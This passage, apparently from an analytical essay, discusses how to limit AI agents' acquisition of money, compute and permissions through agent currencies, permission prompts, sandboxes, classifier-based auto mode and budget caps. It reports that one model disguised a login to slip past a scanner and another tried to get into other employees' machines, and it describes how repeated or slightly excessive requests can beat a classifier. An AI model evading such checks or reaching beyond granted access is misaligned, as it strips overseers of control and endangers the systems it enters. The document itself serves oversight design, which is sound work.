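Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose limiting the markets in which agents trade. They call a set of linked markets for agents a "sandbox economy" and classify such economies by whether people designed them or they emerged unplanned, and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. Without a deliberate change, they expect an unplanned economy in which events very easily affect the human one.

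One of their suggestions is a separate currency for agents. People could exchange it for ordinary money, perhaps with human oversight. If the 500 agents in the example held $4,000 worth of this currency, they could trade with other agents but couldn't rent an ordinary server until they were allowed to convert it. The exchange would also be a natural place to enforce a group limit.

Tomašev and colleagues mainly want to stop a crash among agents from spreading, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably helped to cause a sudden fall in share prices. Their design would do less about power-seeking, because the useful resources may be inside the boundary. For example, they suggest that people could use the currency to secure computing power for AI. Agents that pooled the currency could gather computing power without using ordinary money.

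They also accept that a fully sealed economy would be useless, since agents have to deal with people and businesses. No single company can keep the boundary closed, because that depends on what all the others do. Payment companies are now building services that let agents spend ordinary money, which makes the boundary more open.

### Who can raise a limit

Someone must be able to raise every limit, because a fixed limit, like a fixed list of permitted resources, will turn out to be too restrictive. A fixed limit can even make the behaviour it is meant to prevent more likely. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, agents took forbidden shortcuts far more often when they had no official route.

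In some designs, such as Skyfire's restart method, nobody has to approve an addition to the agent's list of servers. The list then records what the agent has acquired but doesn't limit what it can acquire.

The usual alternative is to ask the user. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. The testers weren't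 working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would.

Users also grant permissions that outlast the task. Anthropic found that nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let it run any shell command or any program in a language such as Python, which gives it much the same access.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one in which the user chooses the folders and network addresses in advance, so the agent doesn't have to ask about commands that stay within them. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, reports that this cut requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests, so a session with 100 requests would have 16. If approval fatigue works as it did in the experiment, the user would then catch perhaps 17% of dangerous requests instead of 5%, which is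 still poor. The remaining requests are also likely to include the hard ones, because Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability in a sandbox needs configuring.

Another model can decide instead, as in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews each action. This mode has been the default on most individual and team plans since August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands the testers saw. Having the testers check as well would have added little, because they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

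The classifier can still fail against an agent that keeps trying. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed about 30% of the time. Auto mode limits the number of tries by returning to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent that repeatedly asks for slightly more than it needs would be harder to catch than one issuing the plainly dangerous commands used in the experiment.

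People seem to oversee agents better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. The plans may just be worse than the requests, but the difference at least suggests that people read them. Whether to raise an agent's budget or add a cloud account could be a decision of that size. OpenAI took a similar approach after the break-in at Hugging Face. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that each workload had to pass its own review before it could resume.

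### Limits and the agent's aims

These limits don't change what the agent is trying to do, and critics can fairly object that this leaves the real problem unsolved. Limits may even hide the problem, since an agent that can't reach spare servers behaves just like one that wouldn't use them if it could. The boundary failures of 2026 also show that some agents look for ways around the limits. In one of OpenAI's long runs, a scanner blocked the model from using a login, and the model disguised the login to get it past the scanner.

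Defenders can reply that a limit is useful even if it doesn't change an agent's aims, because it makes excessive acquisition easier to see, slows it down and gives people time to correct it. The example of 500 agents shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose the agents need $100,000 for a harmful purpose and could take it in a day if nothing stopped them, and auditors have a 1% chance of noticing each day.

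| Limit | Spare money a day | Days to reach $100,000 | Chance that auditors notice in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 1 | 1% |
| A budget for each agent | $4,000 | 25 | 22% |
| A shared cap | $500 | 200 | 87% |

The table makes the limits look somewhat more effective than they are, because auditors are less likely to notice $500 a day than $4,000. It also assumes that the harm requires a lot of money. An agent with an administrator's login can do great damage in minutes, and a persuasive message costs nothing. The reply therefore works well for money and computing power, which are measured in amounts, and much less well for credentials and influence.

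Extra time helps only if people use it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt the output of any model in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The decision may take far longer, as it did after the first alert about the ExploitGym agents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives guidelines for the safety evidence that OpenAI thinks developers should need before they continue training their most advanced models, and these now include investigating such incidents.

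Developers can also correct the agent's behaviour, which partly answers the objection. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved. In the replayed tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity, but the misses included the model's attempt to get into other employees' machines, which is the kind of excess a limit is supposed to reveal.
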